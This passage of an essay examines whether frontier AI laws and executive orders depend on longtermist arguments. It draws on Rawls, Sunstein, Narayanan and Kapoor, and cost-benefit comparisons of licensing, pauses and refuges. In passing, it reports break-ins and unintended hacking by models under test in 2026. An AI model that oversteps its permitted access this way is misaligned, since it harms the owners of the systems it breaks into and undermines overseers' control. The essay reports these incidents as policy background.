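The charge of regulatory capture fits SB 53 poorly in one respect. Captured rules usually burden small rivals, while most of the bill's duties fall on companies of Anthropic's size and spare start-ups. But Anthropic also told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and more from any large competitor that had been doing less. That gave the company a commercial reason to support it, whatever other reasons its leaders had.

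Opponents of regulation have spent heavily too. Lazzaro puts the combined cost of federal lobbying in 2022 by five large technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) at just under $69 million. The gifts to Horizon and RAND in 2023 came to about $28 million. The sums are not directly comparable, because the companies also lobbied on subjects such as tax and competition law, while some of the gifts paid for research and training.

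In August 2025, investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

Opponents also had better access to the White House when Trump was preparing order 14409. His officials briefly considered requiring licenses for the most powerful models, CSIS reports, but Sacks helped keep the scheme voluntary. Axios' *AI+ Government* concluded that "for now, the accelerationists have won out," referring to people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

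### Other reasons governments acted

Security officials worried about hacking without prompting from longtermists. By June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were arguing over who should lead the response to the newest models and how quickly, though both accepted that there was a problem. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The order they were carrying out gives the National Security Agency so large a role that Tech Policy Press objected to an intelligence agency helping to decide who gets early access to models.

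Pressure from voters is a weaker explanation for Trump's order. CSIS notes that most Americans remain sceptical of AI, and Axios found opposition growing within Trump's own party before the midterm elections. This may explain why he wanted to be seen to act, but not why the order was milder than much of the public wanted.

Warnings from the companies fit the timing of the policy change better than longtermist advocacy does. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the government's testing centre signed up three more developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order with "a clear road map" for evaluating models before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* describes the order that followed as a fundamental change from the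 earlier hands-off approach.

The origin claim does not easily explain this reversal. Trump's AI adviser had publicly attacked the companies and groups that wanted regulation, yet Trump's officials resumed testing frontier models once one of the models could find flaws in software that banks rely on. Longtermist donors still had some connections. A job notice posted by Rutgers lists the White House and the Department of War among Horizon's placements, though it gives no dates. A critic could also point out that Moskovitz had helped fund the company that built Mythos, though that would make him partly responsible for the danger as well as for the warning.

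The break-ins by models under test in the summer of 2026 explain much of the policy activity that followed, including the European Commission's requests for information, the passage on unintended hacking in Trump's September accord, and the investigations of OpenAI by California and Alabama. They came too late to explain the Bletchley summit, the AI Act, or the California and New York laws.

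## What government adoption shows about the critique

Governments in Europe, North America and Asia now have policies on frontier models, and people who reject the cosmic-stakes critique can cite this in their favour. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Governments have adopted policies to make frontier AI safer.
2. The reasons they gave concern people who are alive now or soon will be.
3. Those reasons are good enough to justify the policies.
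4. The case for these policies therefore does not depend on cosmic stakes.

The conclusion requires only that the reasons be good enough. If the danger of hacked hospitals justifies testing models for hacking ability, it would do so even if no government had ever run a test. But adoption is evidence that the reasons are good enough, because officials had to defend them to voters, companies and rival parties, most of whom had no interest in longtermism.

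### How much adoption proves

Most of the policies that governments have adopted are mild. Only the European Union can fine a developer for failing to reduce a risk, and no government in this debate requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Counting governments also overstates how many separate judgements they made, because EU legislators reused a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration and New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. Trump's return to testing is better evidence, because it reversed his administration's own policy.

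Stated reasons may differ from real ones. Suppose two legislators vote for a rule that developers must report serious incidents, and both say it will help prevent cyberattacks. That is the first legislator's real reason, but the second thinks cyberattacks alone would not justify the rule, and votes for it because of the trillions of people who might live in the far future. The second legislator has misled the public, but this does not make the rule harder to justify. The dependence claim is about whether the stated reason is good enough, which does not depend on a legislator's motive.

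Hidden motives matter more after a law passes, since officials who share them may interpret the law too broadly. One way to check for such motives is to compare the law's details with its stated purpose. A threshold of 50 casualties, for example, suggests that the legislature was not concerned only with extinction.

Adoption doesn't prove that a policy is right. Governments can agree on a mistake, and a reason that justifies a weak measure may not justify a strong one. A suspicion that a bridge is unsafe justifies inspecting it, but closing it for ten years would require much stronger evidence.

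Some philosophers would question governments' reasons even with the far future left out. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran examines contractualism, the view that an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them up. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, who already has it. A cheap pill for everyone would save 5,000 lives on average, but nobody in the large group has a complaint nearly as strong as Arthur's.

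Contractualists who judge a policy by its results rather than by each person's prospects can still favour the pill, because some of the 100 million will almost certainly die without it. But in a catastrophe either nearly everyone dies or nobody does, so in most cases a government that reduces the risk will have saved no one. Curran directs this argument against longtermism, but it applies equally to a catastrophe that would kill only people now alive. It even seems to imply that a government should not protect a city of ten million from a volcano if the money could cure one dying patient.

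Curran accepts that this would be hard to believe, and replies that governments prevent natural disasters through long-running programmes. No single project is likely to save anyone, but over many projects a government can expect to save some people. The same reply works for policies against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which are frequent enough for a programme to prevent some of them, but it works badly for a single loss of control that kills everyone. So for a contractualist, the more ordinary harms in the official texts provide most of the justification.

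### How opponents can support the same law

The political philosopher John Rawls asked how people with conflicting religions and moral philosophies, which he called "comprehensive doctrines", can live under laws that all of them have reason to respect. He assumed that a free society will always contain several reasonable doctrines. His answer in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) is "public reason", which means that officials should justify their decisions on fundamental questions with reasons they think other citizens could reasonably accept as free and equal people.

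A reason must be one that other citizens could reasonably be expected to accept, not just understand. In Rawls's example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but Calvin could not reasonably have expected him to accept that reason.

Rawls treats secular moral doctrines the same way as religious ones. So an official who says a law is necessary because a universe with more happy lives is better has the same problem as one who says God commands it. Both appeal to a doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject. Nearly all reasonable citizens could accept "This law will make it harder to shut down your hospital" as a reason.

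The requirement applies to judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office, but not to philosophers, charities or newspapers. Even a senator may cite a comprehensive doctrine in a debate, as long as someone in due course gives political reasons that are sufficient for whatever the doctrine was meant to support. Rawls calls this condition the proviso, and he thinks that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met it, although many of their arguments were religious. A longtermist senator could meet it for a reporting rule by pointing to cyberattacks, but would need another reason to justify a much more drastic policy.

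Rawls also requires officials to be sincere, meaning that they must believe the reasons they offer are sufficient. The legislator who privately thinks cyberattacks don't justify the reporting rule fails this test, while a longtermist colleague who thinks they do passes, even if that colleague is motivated by concern for the far future.

Rawls meant these standards for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is probably neither, but the standards are still useful for sorting reasons. They also allow some appeals to the future. Rawls counts "the blessings of liberty for ourselves and our posterity" among political values, and he thinks of a political society as continuing indefinitely. An official could therefore argue that a country must survive for future generations without claiming that a larger future population makes its survival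 more valuable.

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons draw on Rawls's best-known thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. They argue that these people would care so much about existential risk that they would have reason to reject a guarantee of democracy if another system might reduce the risk more. Few governments would want to defend that conclusion in public, but the argument does suggest that concern about extinction can come from a theory of justice as well as from longtermist calculations.

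In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, lectures given at Harvard, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result in a particular case and a modest explanation for it but do not agree on the deeper theory. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species even if some think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will one day yield a medicine.

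California's rule on reporting critical safety incidents could attract a similar group. A longtermist might hope that reports will give early warning of a loss of control over AI that could end humanity's future. A union organiser might want companies to stop hiding their mistakes from workers. An economist might like the rule because it provides information at low cost, and a police chief because criminals use these models. They only need to agree that developers should report incidents and roughly how soon.

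People can agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it requires. The governments at Bletchley did this when they endorsed safety and left each country to decide what to do about it. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree about an abstraction often turn to something more particular. The California and New York legislators settled on figures for casualties and damage without having to agree on what makes a disaster catastrophic in principle.

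Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed this kind of agreement for AI policy nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. They thought that researchers concerned with present harms could cooperate with those concerned with advanced AI on disinformation, military AI and the publication of risky research. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found that the two groups supported many of the same policy proposals. They thought the groups disagreed mostly about how likely people were to lose control of AI, though the groups also had different moral priorities.

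Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. The longtermist and the union organiser might disagree as soon as somebody proposed a ten-year pause. They might also agree on a policy that both would have rejected after a longer argument. Agreement also does not make a rule good. Sunstein's example is a ban on work for everyone under twenty, which people could interpret in the same way but which would still be unjust and inefficient.

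### Dependence without the far future

All this is strong evidence against the dependence claim for modest measures. People with very different philosophies have accepted reporting rules and model tests, the burdens are small, and some of the harms have already happened. This evidence does not extend to drastic measures, because governments have not adopted any and nobody knows whether such a broad group would support one.

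An argument can also support drastic action without appealing to the far future. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a risk of this size would call for such action, possibly including a halt to AI development, but they reject the 1% estimate.

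The critics cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave a figure close to zero. Without past cases to go on, anyone estimating the risk would need an accepted theory from which to calculate it. Such a theory partly exists for asteroids, but not for AI.

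Narayanan and Kapoor then make an argument much like Rawls's. They say a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count these probabilities among such beliefs. Rawls wanted officials to rely on evidence the public can examine. If a minister bans a technology because of an estimate nobody can check, citizens who doubt the estimate are in much the same position as citizens who do not share the minister's religion.

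Governments can't always avoid judgements of this kind, though. They have to decide how likely an enemy is to attack, and a decision to leave AI alone also depends on a view about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Their reply is strong against calls to stop AI development but weak against calls for a company to publish its safety plan.

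A critic who gives up the dependence claim can therefore still oppose a pause. Their disagreement with supporters of a pause would be about the next few decades rather than trillions of future people.

### When the source of an idea matters

Critics who make the origin claim have found real evidence that longtermist funders and advocates influenced policy. But concluding from this evidence alone that the policies are wrong is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Suppose a company that sells water filters says that a town's water contains lead. The company's interest in selling filters doesn't affect the amount of lead, which a laboratory can measure.

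Bristow and colleagues report a similar reply to critics who trace worries about AI to eugenics and other discredited ideas. Some researchers, including people outside the AI safety community, answer that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

Who paid for research on AI matters more when others cannot check the results. If other institutes can repeat a hacking test, its funding is little reason for extra scrutiny. Funding is a much stronger reason to scrutinise an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, because the estimate relies almost entirely on somebody's judgement.

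Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a good track record does not solve this problem. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports a figure below 1% and so badly overstates rare dangers. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. A group of forecasters could therefore keep overestimating the risks of AI without anyone being able to prove it from their scores. Forecasters who underestimate the risks are easier to identify, but only after a disaster has happened.

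Forecasts of AI risk could plausibly be biased, because many forecasters belong to the effective altruist community, where worry about AI is common. A company's claim that its models are safe calls for the same caution, because the company would lose money if regulators disagreed.

Scrutiny is also reasonable when an interested group chooses what officials see. An adviser can give a minister ten accurate papers on loss of control and none on discrimination. Checking each paper would not reveal the omission, so the minister may never notice it.

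Shulman and Thornley recognise that the public may fear what longtermists would do with power. They advise longtermists to commit to policies that pass a cost-benefit test that also counts what citizens would pay out of concern for others, and not to press governments in private for more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has kept this promise, but they can see whether officials start asking for measures that their published reasons don't support.

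### How catastrophe can crowd out other harms

The priority claim holds up best, because attention can shift towards catastrophe without anyone mentioning the far future. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an argument of this kind in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), four months before the Bletchley summit. They wrote that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Governments were starting to set their own research priorities.

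Lazar and Nelson objected that the technical approach then dominant in AI safety could not answer the most important questions. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to. For example, testers might confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests as it was trained to. But examining the model alone would not show whether a short-staffed hospital might let it make decisions that nobody checks, or whether a developer that is behind its rivals might skip the tests.

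Their argument is about "current and potential dangers", so it does not imply that governments should ignore future ones. The break-ins of 2026 give it some support. Better-behaved models might have prevented them, but developers might also have prevented them by setting up their tests properly.

Müller and Spielkamp explain how catastrophe can dominate a policy debate. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so work to prevent it looks neutral, while questions about discrimination or the power of large companies divide people. They connect this to longtermism, but the same thing can happen without it. For example, a committee might have time for only one bill. All ten members want to keep AI from helping terrorists make weapons. Six want to regulate hiring software, but they can't agree on what fair hiring is. The committee will probably pass the weapons bill, even if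 every member cares only about the next five years.

Public reason and incompletely theorized agreements may make this worse. They help opponents cooperate by directing them to harms everyone recognises, and few laws are as widely acceptable as one against mass death. People whose injuries are politically controversial may wait longer for help. The committee may still have been right to deal with the deadliest danger first in the weapons bill, but its members should not take their easy agreement as evidence that they chose the most important problem.

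Müller and Spielkamp also think that companies find extinction a convenient subject, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if humanity dies out. Safety research can also make a company look responsible while harms such as the emotional manipulation of users get less attention. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now, because a loss of control can now cost a company money well before it threatens humanity, as OpenAI and Anthropic may find if the European Commission opens formal investigations.

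Talk of catastrophe can also hide political choices. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that fear of losing an AI race to China can make chip export controls look like a safety measure, although the resulting tension may make a catastrophe more likely. Voters might disagree about that trade-off if someone presented it as one.

Longtermists could also affect government priorities without this showing in any official justification. Shulman and Thornley note that, with a fixed budget, a strongly longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. They use Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Each programme in the new budget could still have a good present-day justification, even if the balance between them reflected concern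 for the far future, so critics would have to compare whole budgets to detect the influence.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article by a co-author of a review of 383 AI safety papers, argues that a credible agenda should keep unlikely catastrophes in view but put risks that people can already measure and reduce first. It adds that too much emphasis on extreme cases may make practical lawmakers suspicious of the whole subject, which gives even advocates who care only about catastrophes some reason to accept that order.

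### Which policies need which reasons

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer when people say which policy they mean, because a reason that easily supports one policy may give almost no support to another.

| Policy | Burden on people now | Present-day reason that would be enough | What counting the far future adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and testing | Small | A modest chance of a serious cyberattack or a new weapon | Nothing that the policy needs |
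| Licensing | Larger, especially for small developers | Evidence of severe harm and a test that can identify dangerous models | A reason to accept weaker evidence |
| A long pause | Very large | A high estimate of near-term risk and good grounds to think a pause would lower it | A substitute for the high estimate |
| Refuges for survivors | Large for the few people they would save | Little beyond what citizens would give for future people | Most of the case |

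Transparency and testing are the easiest policies to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A published safety plan can qualify because it may also help people who worry about fraud or discrimination, depending on what the law requires companies to disclose. Testing costs more, but a flaw that testers find in a model's safeguards is worth fixing whatever the chance of extinction.

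Licensing needs more justification, but that justification need not appeal to the far future. Governments license medicines and aircraft to protect people alive today. The difficulty with frontier models is finding a reliable way to tell which ones to refuse. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. About eleven out of every twelve flagged models would be safe. Such mistakes are tolerable if flagged models only get a closer look, but much more serious if the government bans them all.

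Licensing would also burden some people more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on models that anyone can download. A government would have to explain to the people and companies who benefit from these models why they should give them up because of a speculative risk. A good test of a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a nerve agent, would support that explanation much better than a survey of experts.

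The case for a long pause depends mostly on the estimate of near-term risk. Suppose a worldwide five-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone, but would also delay medical advances that could have saved a million lives a year, or five million in total. Suppose also that two people judge the pause by its effect on the eight billion people now alive, without counting future people. The one who accepts the AI experts' median of 3% would expect the pause to save 24 million people, and would support it. The one who accepts the forecasters' 0.38% would expect it to save about three million, and would oppose it.

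Counting a hundred trillion expected future people would turn the opponent into a supporter, because the pause would then save 38 billion more expected lives. The far future can therefore change the decision of someone who thinks the near-term risk is small, but not of someone who already thinks it is high. A critic who hears a call for a long pause should ask how high the speaker thinks the near-term risk is.

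The example also depends heavily on what a pause would achieve. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, the person who believes the 3% estimate would expect it to save 2.4 million lives and would oppose it as well. A pause that only one country observed might achieve even less. Supporters therefore have to defend uncertain estimates of both the size of the danger and the effect of the pause.

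Present-day reasons give little support for building refuges. Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that only its residents would survive. The refuge would save ten lives on average, at $100 million each, more than eight times what the US Department of Transportation is willing to pay to prevent one death. A longtermist would consider the price low because those 1,000 people might have trillions of descendants.

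Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good" for this reason, and none of the frontier AI policies governments have adopted pays for one. A democracy could still build them if enough citizens wanted to, and public opinion seems easy to change. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.
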